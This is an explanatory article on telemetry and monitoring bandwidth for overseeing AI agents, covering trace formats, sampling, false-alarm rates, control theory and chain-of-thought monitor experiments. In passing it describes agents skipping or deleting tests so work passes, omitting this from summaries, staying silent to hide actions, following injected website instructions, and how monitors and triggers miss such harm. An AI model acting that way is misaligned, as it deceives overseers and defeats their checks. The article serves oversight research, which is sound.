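# Monitoring bandwidth and telemetry for overseeing advanced AI systems

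## What an AI agent can report, and to whom

Telemetry is data that a system, or an instrument attached to it, sends automatically to whoever oversees it. A spacecraft, for example, transmits temperatures and battery voltages to the ground. AI systems also produce telemetry, and much of it comes from AI agents. These are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools such as a web browser or a command line, sometimes for hours without human help. The overseer is the person, team, company or public body responsible for noticing when such a system goes wrong and for acting on it.

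Monitoring bandwidth is how much usable information about a system reaches an overseer per unit of time. It depends on the overseer as much as on the system. An agent can fill a disk with records and its overseers can still learn nothing, because nobody reads the records or because they leave out what the overseers need to know. Some overseers monitor a system continuously and in detail. Others rely on sparse reports, made at long intervals, by sample, or only when a stated condition is met. Overseers in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight and arms control have had decades to work out which approach suits them, while companies that run AI agents are still choosing.

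The phrase has an older use in work on iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems by breaking hard questions into easier ones. In that work, a "high-bandwidth" overseer sees a large amount of input at once, while a "low-bandwidth" overseer sees only a small piece of it.

### One run and the records it leaves

In an invented example, a company's billing service charges some customers twice, and an engineer tells an agent to find the fault, fix it and submit the change for a colleague's approval. Over forty minutes the agent calls its language model 60 times and its tools 90 times, asks a second agent to search the server logs, edits two files, runs the tests and writes a short summary. One agent's work on one task, from start to finish, is called a run. The run's transcript, which is the full text record of inputs, written reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs, comes to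 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 90,000 words. These figures are illustrative, but they give an idea of how much the layers of the record differ in size.

Identity and permissions are set before the agent does anything. This layer records which agent is at work, on which model, under whose account and with what rights. For the billing run, it would show that the agent could edit the code and read the server logs, and perhaps also that it could write to the live payments database, which the task did not require. It would not show which of these rights the agent used. The recorded identity can also be that of the wrong party. In the documentation of its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, Anthropic warns that the identity fields come from the credential that the software uses to connect to the company. If one service acts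 for many people, every action carries the service's credential, so the developer has to add the end user's identity to each request. Without that step, the records for a billing agent that a whole department shares through one account would identify only the account.

Tool calls and their results are the records closest to the agent's effects on the world. They show an overseer the command that ran the tests, the lines the agent changed and the output that came back. They do not show the reason for each step, and the results contain only what the tool returned, so a line reading "all tests passed" is no evidence about a bug that no test covers. The model also does not always receive a tool's full output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a software agent that fails to correct a bug because it never observes all the error messages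 in the terminal. The problem there is in the scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes text between model and tools. To find it, an investigator needs both the tool's raw output and the text that the model received.

Messages between agents are another layer of telemetry. When the billing agent asks its helper to look for duplicate charges since Monday, the request and reply show who asked for what and which facts the billing agent then relied on, but not how the helper got its answer. If the helper searched only one of four servers, its reply may not mention this, and the overseer has to combine the two agents' records to find out.

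The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, and it is the part of the transcript most likely to reveal an intention. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent openly planned, in its chain of thought, to cheat by skipping the tests that its code had to pass. In the billing run, the chain of thought might show the agent weighing whether to repair the code or relax the failing test. But the model writes this text itself and may leave out considerations that shaped its next action. Experiments are needed to measure how much the chain of thought improves detection.

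The model also produces activations, the numbers computed inside a neural network as it processes each token. If the model has 100 layers and each yields 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, one token produces 2 megabytes. The run's 120,000 tokens then produce 240 gigabytes, half a million times the size of the transcript. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so researchers train probes, small classifiers that read activations to detect a given property and can reduce them to a score. Whoever operates the model can collect activations, but the billing company, which rents its model over the internet, normally doesn't see them.

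Resource use covers time, tokens, money, processor load and network traffic. It can reveal an agent stuck in a loop, or a task that suddenly uses fifty times the usual amount. It doesn't show what the resources were used for, since an hour of honest debugging can use as much as an hour spent on something else. Token counts also overstate how much distinct text there is to review, because an agent normally resends the transcript so far to its model at every step. If a transcript reaches 120,000 tokens over 60 calls and averages 60,000 tokens per call, the input tokens total 3.6 million.

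The last layer is the agent's summary, four or five sentences on the cause, the fix and the passing tests. It is often the only layer the engineer reads, and the agent decides what goes into it. If the agent switched off a slow test and left that out, only someone who compares the summary with the tool calls would notice.

| Layer | Rough volume in the billing run | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
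| Identity and permissions | Under 1 kilobyte | The company's access-control system |
| Tool calls and results | 88,000 tokens, about 350 kilobytes | The agent writes the call; the surrounding software logs the call and the result |
| Messages between agents | 6,700 tokens, about 27 kilobytes | The two agents; the channel between them can keep a copy |
| Chain of thought | 20,000 tokens, about 80 kilobytes | The agent's model |
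| Activations | About 240 gigabytes | An instrument on the servers that run the model |
| Resource use | Tens of kilobytes | Meters at the model's provider and on the company's machines |
| Summary | 300 tokens, about 1 kilobyte | The agent |

(The engineer's instructions and the standing instructions to the model make up the remaining 5,000 tokens.)

An overseer can put the most trust in records that the agent had no hand in making, and some records are more independent of the agent than others. Software on the agent's own machine can log each step, but it shares that machine with whatever the agent runs. A gateway is more separate from the agent. *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one from Snowflake, a data-storage company. The customer points the agent at the gateway, with no other change to the agent, and the gateway logs each model call and tool call that passes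 through it, along with the identity behind the call and a status such as "denied by policy". It has no record of traffic that takes another route.

### What a trace contains, field by field

Few companies send whole transcripts to their overseers. They usually send traces, which are structured, time-stamped logs of the steps in a run and may leave out the content of those steps. Most tools now write traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard that software companies were already using to track requests through their servers. A trace consists of spans. Each span records one timed operation, with a name, a start, an end, an identifier, the identifier of the span that caused it, and a set of labelled values. A supplement for generative AI, the GenAI semantic conventions, standardizes the labels so that one company's viewer can correctly interpret traces from another company's agent.

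On October 14, 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta that sends such traces from its developer platform to any compatible tool. According to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), every agent turn, model call and tool use arrives with its latency, token counts and identifiers. In the vocabulary of the conventions, the billing run would look roughly like this, with most of its steps cut and with invented names for the agents and tools:

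```
invoke_agent    billing-fixer           40 min
  chat            model call             6 s
  execute_tool    read_file              0.1 s
  chat            model call             9 s
  execute_tool    run_tests             74 s     error
  invoke_agent    log-searcher           5 min
    chat            model call           4 s
    execute_tool    search_logs         31 s
  chat            model call            12 s
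  execute_tool    edit_file              0.2 s
  execute_tool    run_tests             71 s
```

Much of the information is in the indentation. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the guide to a rival platform that uses the same span names, explains that the outer span covers one turn (a request to an agent and its response). Model calls, tool runs and approval requests nest inside it, and a helper's work goes under the operation that called the helper. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, adds that when one agent calls another, the first should record the call and the second should record its own steps under its own name. Without that rule, an overseer could not tell which agent had searched the logs.

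Each span then carries fields such as these.

| Field | Value in the billing run | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | billing-fixer | Groups all runs by agents of this kind |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | billing-fixer-production | Picks out one installed copy |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | A random string | Ties together several turns of one session |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model's name | Shows which model the agent asked for |
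| `gen_ai.tool.name` | run_tests | Shows which tool the agent used |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | A random string | Tells one call of the tool from the next |

Adoption is uneven even within one company. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, fills in the conversation, model and tool fields, but Honeycomb notes that it sets no agent name and uses its own span names. Customers who want to compare it with other agents therefore have to translate its telemetry.

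For an overseer, the trace's omissions matter more than its contents. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies, lists two settings for the new export, "Metadata only", which is the default, and "Full content". The Agent SDK has a similar default. According to Anthropic, once a developer turns on the SDK's telemetry, every span records durations, model names and tool names, and usually token counts, but the content that the agent reads and writes is left out unless the developer opts in. For the billing run, a default trace would therefore show that the agent edited a file at a certain minute and that the tests then ran without an error. It would omit the edit itself, the engineer's request, the test output, the chain of thought and the summary. Of the layers described above, resource use is the only one that the trace would record nearly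 in full.

The reason is privacy. Prompts and tool results can hold customers' names, passwords or trade secrets, and a trace often goes to an outside company. Anthropic tells developers to leave content off unless the system that stores the traces has approval to hold such data, and Digital Matters advises agencies to get a client's consent in writing. This is a sensible way to protect the people in the data, but it makes it harder to use traces as Anthropic recommends in its announcement: "Review its traces, then widen its access as it proves reliable." A reviewer with only metadata can establish that an agent finishes its work and seldom triggers errors, but needs the content to tell whether the agent kept to its task.

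Products differ in how much detail they record by default. Niemi, in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, describes how a search-software company's security team monitors two Anthropic agents on employees' computers. Claude Code leaves out prompts and tool arguments unless the company chooses to include them, while Cowork, a desktop assistant, sends full details automatically. According to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*, Claude in Excel, Word and Outlook sends the complete audit trail, including prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents. Cloudflare supports one toolkit that stores no messages by default and another that stores all of them. Overseers therefore need to know what a company's traces contain, as well as whether tracing is switched on.

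The events that Elastic collects from both agents include prompts, model calls, errors, tool results and a decision for each tool call, which records whether a person approved the call or the software allowed it automatically. The decisions are particularly useful for oversight because they show how much human checking took place in a run, even with all content stripped out.

A trace can also be incomplete for technical reasons. By default, if the Agent SDK fails to deliver telemetry, it discards the data without an error message and the agent keeps working. The SDK also sends data in batches, so a process that stops suddenly loses its last batch, which may cover the seconds an investigator would want to see. A developer can turn on error messages and shorten the interval between batches. Without these changes, an overseer who receives no data cannot tell whether the agent is inactive or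 the connection has failed.

### Five choices inside one word

"More bandwidth" can mean at least five things, and an organisation can have plenty of one and little of another. Coverage is the share of runs that a monitor examines. A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads telemetry and flags what looks wrong. Detail is how much of each run the record holds, from a bare trace up to activations. Latency is the time between an event and an overseer learning of it. Retention is how long the record survives, and audience is who may see the record.

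Suppose the billing company performs 10,000 runs like the one above each day. Bare traces take up 1.5 gigabytes a day, at about 150 spans per run and a kilobyte per span. The transcripts take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Full activations would need 2.4 million gigabytes, and no customer and few developers would keep them. At these sizes, a company has little reason other than privacy to store less than the full text of every run. Yet Snowflake reports that teams often sample or drop agent telemetry to control costs, "leaving gaps when they need the data most". Snowflake sells storage for such data and has an interest in the complaint, but telemetry can indeed grow large. A trace that stores the full input of every model call stores the same growing transcript repeatedly, which takes 3.6 million tokens per run instead of 120,000, or about 144 gigabytes a day. Storing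 each piece of text only once avoids most of this volume without losing detail.

Reading transcripts takes far more resources than recording them. At 250 words a minute, a person needs six hours to read one transcript of 90,000 words, nine times as long as the run itself. Reading a day's output would take 7,500 people eight hours each. Recording and reading are separate decisions, and a company that confuses them may count its archive as oversight although nobody looks at it, or may keep no records because it cannot read them all, and so be unable to reconstruct an accident. A run must be recorded as it happens, but an overseer can wait to read the record until there is a reason to.

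An archive does not stop harm in progress, however. That requires checking telemetry while the agent works, and at this scale a monitor has to screen it first. Two numbers describe the monitor's performance: its recall, the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless runs it flags. The overseer reads only what the monitor passes on, so the monitor's errors determine what the overseer can learn.

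Latency, too, depends mostly on when someone reads the data. By default, the Agent SDK sends traces and logs every 5 seconds and running totals every 60 seconds, and a developer can shorten both intervals. If the security team checks its dashboard only on Mondays, it won't see a Tuesday fault for six days, whatever the settings. Faster transmission helps only if a person or an automated system can respond just as quickly.

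How long a company keeps an agent's records and who may read them matter once an incident occurs. A transcript that the company deletes after thirty days is useless for investigating a fault that surfaces after sixty. Anthropic presents control over retention as a reason for business customers to send the Office audit trail to their own system. Access is a separate setting. In Anthropic's web console, only developers and administrators can open the view with a session's content and token use, according to the company's Japanese-language help page on session tracing, *セッショントレーシング*. Snowflake's gateway likewise restricts full prompts and responses to roles that the customer has approved.

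Each possible audience for the billing run needs different information. The engineer needs to know whether the fix is correct, and the security team needs to know whether the agent exceeded its permissions. The model's developer would want to know whether agents used by thousands of customers share a fault, which no single customer could notice. Public authorities may receive a report only after serious harm, or in the form a logging law requires. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert with ongoing access inside an AI company, could in principle see what the developer sees, including the model's activations.

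### Proposals for what agents should report

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out twenty-nine research directions. One of them, interpretable hierarchical reporting, concerns a single person who delegates work to many AI systems. AI systems would report to other AI systems, and these in turn to people, as staff report to managers, in terms that the recipient can understand.

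Hierarchical reporting is a response to scarce reading time. The billing run already has a small hierarchy, in which the helper reports to the first agent and the first agent reports to the engineer, who reads 300 tokens out of 120,000. This saves a great deal of reading but makes the engineer heavily dependent on each intermediate report. If an agent leaves out a fact as unimportant, the reports to every level above will lack it too. Hierarchical reporting is safest when the person at the top can open any lower record at will, which requires someone to have kept those records.

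Outsiders often cannot tell where AI agents are at work or who runs them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three measures that could help: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring of its activity, and logs for later study. Each can be more or less intrusive. For example, an identifier might be only a label on a message, or it might lead to information about the agent's developer and permissions. The measures are easiest to apply where a few large companies host the agents and hardest where users run agents on their own machines. But relying on those companies would give them a detailed view of what everyone does with agents, a problem the paper discusses in terms of privacy and concentration of power.

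*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* traces the causes of incidents, which are events in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea that each incident has a chain of causes from accident investigation in aviation and other fields. They sort the causes into system factors, such as training data or scaffolding; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information the agent encountered; and cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

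Suppose the billing agent deletes real payment records it mistook for test data. It may have misread the name of the database, which is a cognitive error. Contextual factors may have contributed, such as permissions the task did not need or a file containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Or its training may have rewarded passing tests by any route. The deletion and a default trace would look the same in every case. The framework therefore calls for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Public databases of AI incidents seldom hold any of this, because contributions are voluntary and companies do not volunteer chains of thought. For this reason, the paper separates what a report should include from what developers and deployers should retain and give investigators on request.

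Under that division, the overseer has little to review each day but must retain a great deal of data. Even detailed run-level telemetry can fail to show why a model behaves as it does. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. Transcripts of conversations with the model don't contain that explanation, so an investigator would have to look for it in the developer's training records.

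## How sampling, false alarms and delay limit an overseer

An overseer who keeps every transcript still has to decide how many to read, how to choose them and how soon to read them. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs in a month and 10 of them are harmful. The numbers in this example and all the worked examples below are invented.

### Reading a random sample

If the overseer reads a share s of all runs, picked at random, each harmful run escapes with probability 1 − s. All k harmful runs escape with probability (1 − s)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is:

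1 − (1 − s)^k

Reading one run in 1,000 (s = 0.001) means reading 10,000 transcripts. If 10 runs are harmful (k = 10), the overseer has about a 1% chance of finding even one of them. If every month were the same, the first find would take about eight years on average. The table shows how the chance changes with the share read and the number of harmful runs.

| Harmful runs | Read 0.1% | Read 1% | Read 10% | Read 26% |
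|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same 10,000 transcripts are enough to measure a common fault accurately. Suppose the agent claims to have run tests that it skipped in 2% of runs. The sample will contain about 200 such runs, so the overseer can estimate the true rate as between about 1.7% and 2.3% with 95% confidence. This precision depends on the number of transcripts the overseer reads and hardly at all on the total number of runs, so 10,000 transcripts would give about the same precision for 10 billion runs. Sampling therefore suits questions about common behaviour, such as whether a new version of an agent skips tests more often than the old one.

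A random sample with no harmful runs only puts an upper limit on the share of runs that are harmful. If the transcripts of 10,000 runs, drawn at random from 10 million, are all clean, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the harmful share is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for about 3,000 harmful runs. Plant inspectors face the same limit. According to guidance from NAPPO, the North American plant protection organization, sampling can never prove a pest absent, only show with a known level of confidence that infestation is below a given level. The guidance describes 99% confidence as common for plants meant for planting and 80 to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers.

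Inspectors can also start with the confidence they want and calculate the sample they need. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, chooses a sample size that gives it the desired probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity" of material. The agency's formula is an approximation, but the exact calculation never reduces the sample by more than three items in any case relevant to safeguards.

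The method works best when a diverter has to tamper with many items to get enough material, because k is then large. An overseer of AI agents can't rely on such a minimum, since a single run might delete a database or leak a customer's files. With k = 1, the chance of catching the harmful run equals the share of runs read, so 95% confidence requires reading 95% of them.

### Ten thousand false alarms

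A monitor can examine every run, so it avoids the sampling problem, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful runs and about 10,000 of the 9,999,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is true.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If b is the share of runs that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is:

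r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When b is very small, most alarms come from harmless runs unless the false alarm rate is also very small. People tend to overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million audit records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be true. Whether an alarm is likely to be true therefore depends far more on the false alarm rate than on recall. Axelsson assumed his base rates rather than measuring them, but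 the result holds wherever harmful events are very rare.

In the AI example, perfect recall would add one true alarm a month. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would remove 9,900 false alarms a month, but only about one in twelve of the remaining alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless run in 1.1 million.

Still, reviewers will find far more harmful runs by reading the 10,000 alarms than by reading 10,000 random transcripts. The alarms include nine harmful runs, compared with an average of 0.01 in a random sample of that size. Reviewers therefore find 900 times as many harmful runs per hour of reading, which is the ratio of the monitor's recall to its false positive rate.

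Whether people can keep up with the alarms depends on how long each one takes to review. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes about 1,670 hours a month, which would occupy ten or eleven full-time reviewers. But a person reads 2,500 words in ten minutes, less than 3% of a transcript as long as the billing run's, so the monitor has to identify the right passage. Reading every flagged transcript in full would take about 375 people.

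The reviewers also make mistakes. Each would see a true alarm less than once a month, after hundreds of false ones. If they wrongly dismissed a third of the true alarms, the company would catch only 6 of the 10 harmful runs, although the monitor had flagged 9. Axelsson believed that a security officer facing such poor odds would quickly learn to ignore all alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate. In his hypothetical office, with 100 false alarms a day, at most 2% of alarms would be true. This was his opinion and he did not test it with an experiment, but operators of nuclear plants and refineries have had to deal with real floods of alarms.

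An overseer can raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags only the most suspicious runs. This lowers both the false alarm rate and recall, which Axelsson notes are linked. A detector that flags everything, for example, catches every intrusion but has a false alarm rate of 100%. Suppose that a stricter setting gives 50% recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless runs. The company then gets 5 true alarms and 100 false ones a month, few enough for four people to read every flagged transcript in full. But it also misses five harmful runs a month instead of one. That may be acceptable if a harmful run typically wastes an afternoon, but not if it leaks a customer database. A company can also send the alarms to a slower, more accurate monitor before any person sees them.

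Another option is to wait for more evidence, though the agent keeps working in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time" policies for the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. A second signal from the same run can greatly strengthen the evidence of harm, but only if the monitor's errors don't repeat. A monitor that mistakes a routine database clean-up for sabotage may well make the same mistake at the next step.

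Delay, missed harm and false alarms therefore have to be weighed together. The IAEA's advisers reached a similar position in the 1970s. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes how they turned the agency's general objective into four numbers: the quantity of material that matters, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. They submitted values for these in 1977 as provisional guidelines. A monitor's recall corresponds to the detection probability, so a company that reports only recall leaves out the other three.

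### What a delay costs

How much damage a delay allows depends on how the damage grows. If an agent deletes one record a minute, an overseer who steps in after two hours finds four times as much damage as one who steps in after thirty minutes. If the agent instead installs a faulty setting on one server, and each affected server passes it to one more every ten minutes, then 2^(t/10) servers are affected after t minutes. There are 8 after thirty minutes and 4,096 after two hours.

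When the number of affected servers doubles every ten minutes, it depends mostly on the slowest step in the response. Sending traces every second, instead of the Agent SDK's default of every five, would reduce the number by about half a percent. Cutting the time an alarm spends in the reviewers' queue from two hours to thirty minutes would reduce it by a factor of 512. If the alarm comes at six in the evening and the reviewers return at nine the next morning, the number has had time to double 90 times, more than enough for the fault to reach every server the company owns.

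Some harm happens in a single step. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address, the damage is done before any telemetry arrives, and faster reporting can only help with the aftermath. To prevent such harm, the company has to check the action before the agent carries it out, so a false alarm delays legitimate work.

### The least information that could be enough

Control engineers have worked out how little information a controller needs to correct a growing deviation. In their standard model, a sensor reports to a controller through a channel with limited capacity, and the system changes from step i to step i + 1 as follows:

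x(i+1) = A·x(i) + B·u(i) + v(i)

Here x is the deviation from the desired state, u is the controller's correction, v is a random disturbance, and A and B are fixed matrices. The system is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. Its behaviour breaks down into modes, patterns of deviation that each grow or shrink by a constant factor λ, an eigenvalue of A. A mode is unstable if the size of λ exceeds 1. By the data-rate theorem, a controller can keep the deviation bounded only if it receives, per step, more than:

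Σ log₂|λ| bits, summed over the unstable modes

Kostina and Hassibi (2016) recount in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* that earlier researchers found the condition for systems with one mode, and that Tatikonda and Mitter extended it to systems with many modes and bounded disturbances. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, then proved that, for disturbances of unlimited size, the condition is necessary and sufficient to keep the mean-square deviation bounded. Stable modes add nothing to the sum because they die out on their own.

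A deviation that doubles every ten minutes shows why the logarithm appears. If the controller has located the deviation within a certain range, that range is twice as wide ten minutes later. One bit can indicate which half contains the true value, which shrinks the range to its old width. With ten-minute steps, λ = 2 and log₂ 2 = 1, so the minimum is one bit per ten minutes, or 0.1 bit a minute. Disturbances raise this minimum slightly. The transcript of the billing run, at about 500 kilobytes over forty minutes, arrives a million times as fast as 0.1 bit a minute.

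Keeping the deviation small takes more information than keeping it bounded. For one mode with normally distributed disturbances of variance σ², Kostina and Hassibi's formula gives the least rate for holding the mean-square deviation to a target b:

log₂|λ| + ½·log₂(1 + σ²/(b − σ²)) bits per step

Even with unlimited information, no controller can get b below σ², because each new disturbance arrives before the controller can respond. With λ = 2, keeping b at twice σ² requires 1.5 bits per step, and keeping it within 1% of σ² requires 4.3, which is still less than half a bit a minute. In one example that Kostina and Hassibi plot, raising the rate from about 1.4 to 4.3 bits per step improves control a great deal, but raising it further barely helps.

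These figures strongly support sparse reporting only when someone has already decided what to measure. In the model, the sensor measures the deviation itself, and the engineers know which state they want and how the system responds to a correction. An overseer of AI agents usually has neither such a sensor nor that knowledge. No instrument measures how far an agent has departed from its user's intentions, and the evidence of a departure may be one line in a 90,000-word transcript.

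A twenty-bit message can identify one fault from a list of a million, so bits are not the scarce resource here. The effort goes into detecting that a fault has occurred and working out which one it is, but the theorem covers only the message sent afterwards.

*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that, for linear systems, similar methods can handle holding a system near one point, keeping it within a region and stabilizing it from any starting state, and each problem leads to the same kind of data-rate theorem. For nonlinear systems, these are fundamentally different problems. Nobody has a linear model of an AI agent at work, so the sum over unstable modes can't be used to calculate the data rate needed to oversee one.

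The theorem is still useful for narrower faults that an overseer already understands. For example, a company that knows a runaway agent doubles spending can monitor spending and ignore the rest of the transcript.

### Reports sent on a trigger

A sensor can report at fixed intervals or only when its reading crosses a limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared the two methods on an integrator, a simple system that adds up random disturbances and so drifts away from zero. Under periodic sampling, the controller measures and corrects the drift at intervals of length h. Under event-based sampling, it resets the drift to zero only when the drift reaches a distance d in either direction. Reaching that distance takes an average time of d², in the model's units, so setting d² = h gives both methods the same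 average number of corrections.

The comparison is fair when both controllers can reset the drift instantly. The periodic method then leaves an average squared deviation of h/2, and the event-based method leaves h/6. This threefold gain comes from timing alone, because the periodic controller makes some corrections when almost nothing has drifted and reacts late when the drift is fast. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger gain of 4.7, but part of it comes from the instant reset, because they compare event-based resets with a conventional periodic controller that holds each correction steady until the next measurement. The gain from timing is larger for unstable systems, and it increases as the average interval lengthens.

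These savings are in reports and corrections. The overseer receives few reports because an instrument at the source constantly checks whether the drift has reached the limit. Åström and Bernhardsson consider a more realistic version in which the sensor measures at short, regular intervals and the controller acts only if the drift has passed d. By their formula, measuring a hundred times in the average interval between corrections comes within about 5% of the ideal result.

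The absence of a report can carry information. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, studied linear systems without disturbances, in which the controller has the trigger rule. When a report arrives without delay, the controller can infer the size of the error from its timing alone and needs one more bit for the direction. The system can then be stabilized at any positive data rate, even below the data-rate theorem's minimum, because the timing also carries information. Past a critical delay, the required rate starts to rise, and it reaches the theorem's minimum when the delay equals the inverse of that minimum. For a deviation that doubles every ten minutes, that delay is ten minutes.

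An overseer can interpret silence this way only if the connection works. A short message at regular intervals would confirm that, using a few bits a minute.

The conditions on the trigger are harder to meet. In Åström and Bernhardsson's model, the trigger responds to the same quantity that the controller is meant to keep small, and it always fires when it should. For an AI agent, someone has to write the trigger in advance, perhaps as "report any attempt to use a forbidden tool". An agent that damages data with a permitted tool then sends no report. If the agent itself decides when the condition holds, a misunderstanding that leads it to act wrongly can also lead it to see nothing to report, and an agent with a reason to hide its action could stay silent. A trigger in separate software, such as a gateway that logs tool calls, does not depend on the agent's honesty, but someone still has to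 choose the right condition.

An overseer can partly check for harm that the trigger missed by reading a random sample of the unreported runs. If 2% of those runs contain such harm, a sample of 10,000 transcripts will include about 200 cases. If only ten runs in 10 million do, the sample has about a 1% chance of including even one.

### Having enough responses

Information helps an overseer steer an agent only if it can change what the overseer does. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby expressed a version of this idea in his law of requisite variety. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) states the law as a requirement that an effective system have at least as many behaviours as there are conditions in its environment that call for different responses. With fewer behaviours, at least two of those conditions would have to share a response. In information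 theory, this means H(X) must be at least H(Y), where X is the system's behaviour, Y is the condition it faces and H is the amount of information in each.

Suppose a security team can only stop an agent or let it continue. If the agent is working normally, the best response is to do nothing. If it has misread its instructions, the best response is to clarify the task. If it holds permissions it should not have, the team should remove them, and if it is following an attacker's text that it found in a file, the team should isolate the file. If these four situations are equally likely, telling them apart takes two bits, but a choice between stopping and continuing can convey only one. More detailed telemetry won't improve the team's response until the team has more options, although the records may help a later investigation.

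The law of requisite variety is a weak guide to how much telemetry to collect. Only conditions that need different responses count towards it, and nobody has a complete list of these for an AI agent. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam also stress that satisfying the law is necessary but not sufficient, since a team with many options can still choose the wrong one. Counting responses can therefore prove that an oversight arrangement is inadequate, but not that it is adequate.

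Ashby's original law also ignores scale. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of an army of ants, which may have more fine-grained variety than its surroundings but still can't move a large object unless the ants coordinate. A thousand reviewers who each judge single runs face a similar problem when a fault affects every customer's agents, because none of them can withdraw the model. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that a large-scale control system need not change in response to a microscopic difference in its environment, so 10 million different transcripts do not call for 10 million responses.

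The right amount of detail therefore depends on the decision. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) suggests that a coarser description of the environment may suffice for large-scale changes. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a new version that skips tests may need to know only how often it does so, which 10,000 random transcripts can show. But an engineer deciding whether to undo one agent's change to the billing code needs the record of that run.

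## Experiments that vary what a monitor can see

A monitor's recall depends partly on which records it receives. Suppose a billing agent gets a failing test to pass by deleting the line that checks for double charges. To a monitor that sees only the agent's actions, this looks the same as an honest repair of an outdated test: an edit to a test file, then a clean test run. A monitor that also reads the chain of thought may see the agent note that the check was correct. Researchers measure how much such sentences help by giving monitors different parts of the same runs and comparing their verdicts with what the agent did.

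### Actions, reasoning or both

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues cite early work at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues as evidence that a monitor could catch misbehaviour more effectively by reading the chain of thought than by watching actions alone. Models often write down what they are about to do. In one of the paper's examples, a model explains that it is transferring money because a website told it to.

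OpenAI now publishes this comparison for its new models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trace the practice to the system card (the safety report released with a model) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released on September 3, 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tests come from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. A grader supplies the correct answer. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what it could see.

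| Monitor | Task inputs | Chain of thought | Tool calls, results and final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actions only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full context | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI tests the monitor with three kinds of questions. In an intervention test, OpenAI changes something in the model's surroundings, such as by adding a hint to a question, and asks the monitor whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the model solves a problem with few valid routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that OpenAI can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The billing company's security team would care most about outcome-property tests. An accident investigator would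 also want good results on intervention tests, because they show whether a monitor can identify what caused a decision.

OpenAI summarizes each monitor's performance with a number called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. One is recall, and the other is the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. Squaring the geometric mean leaves their product:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

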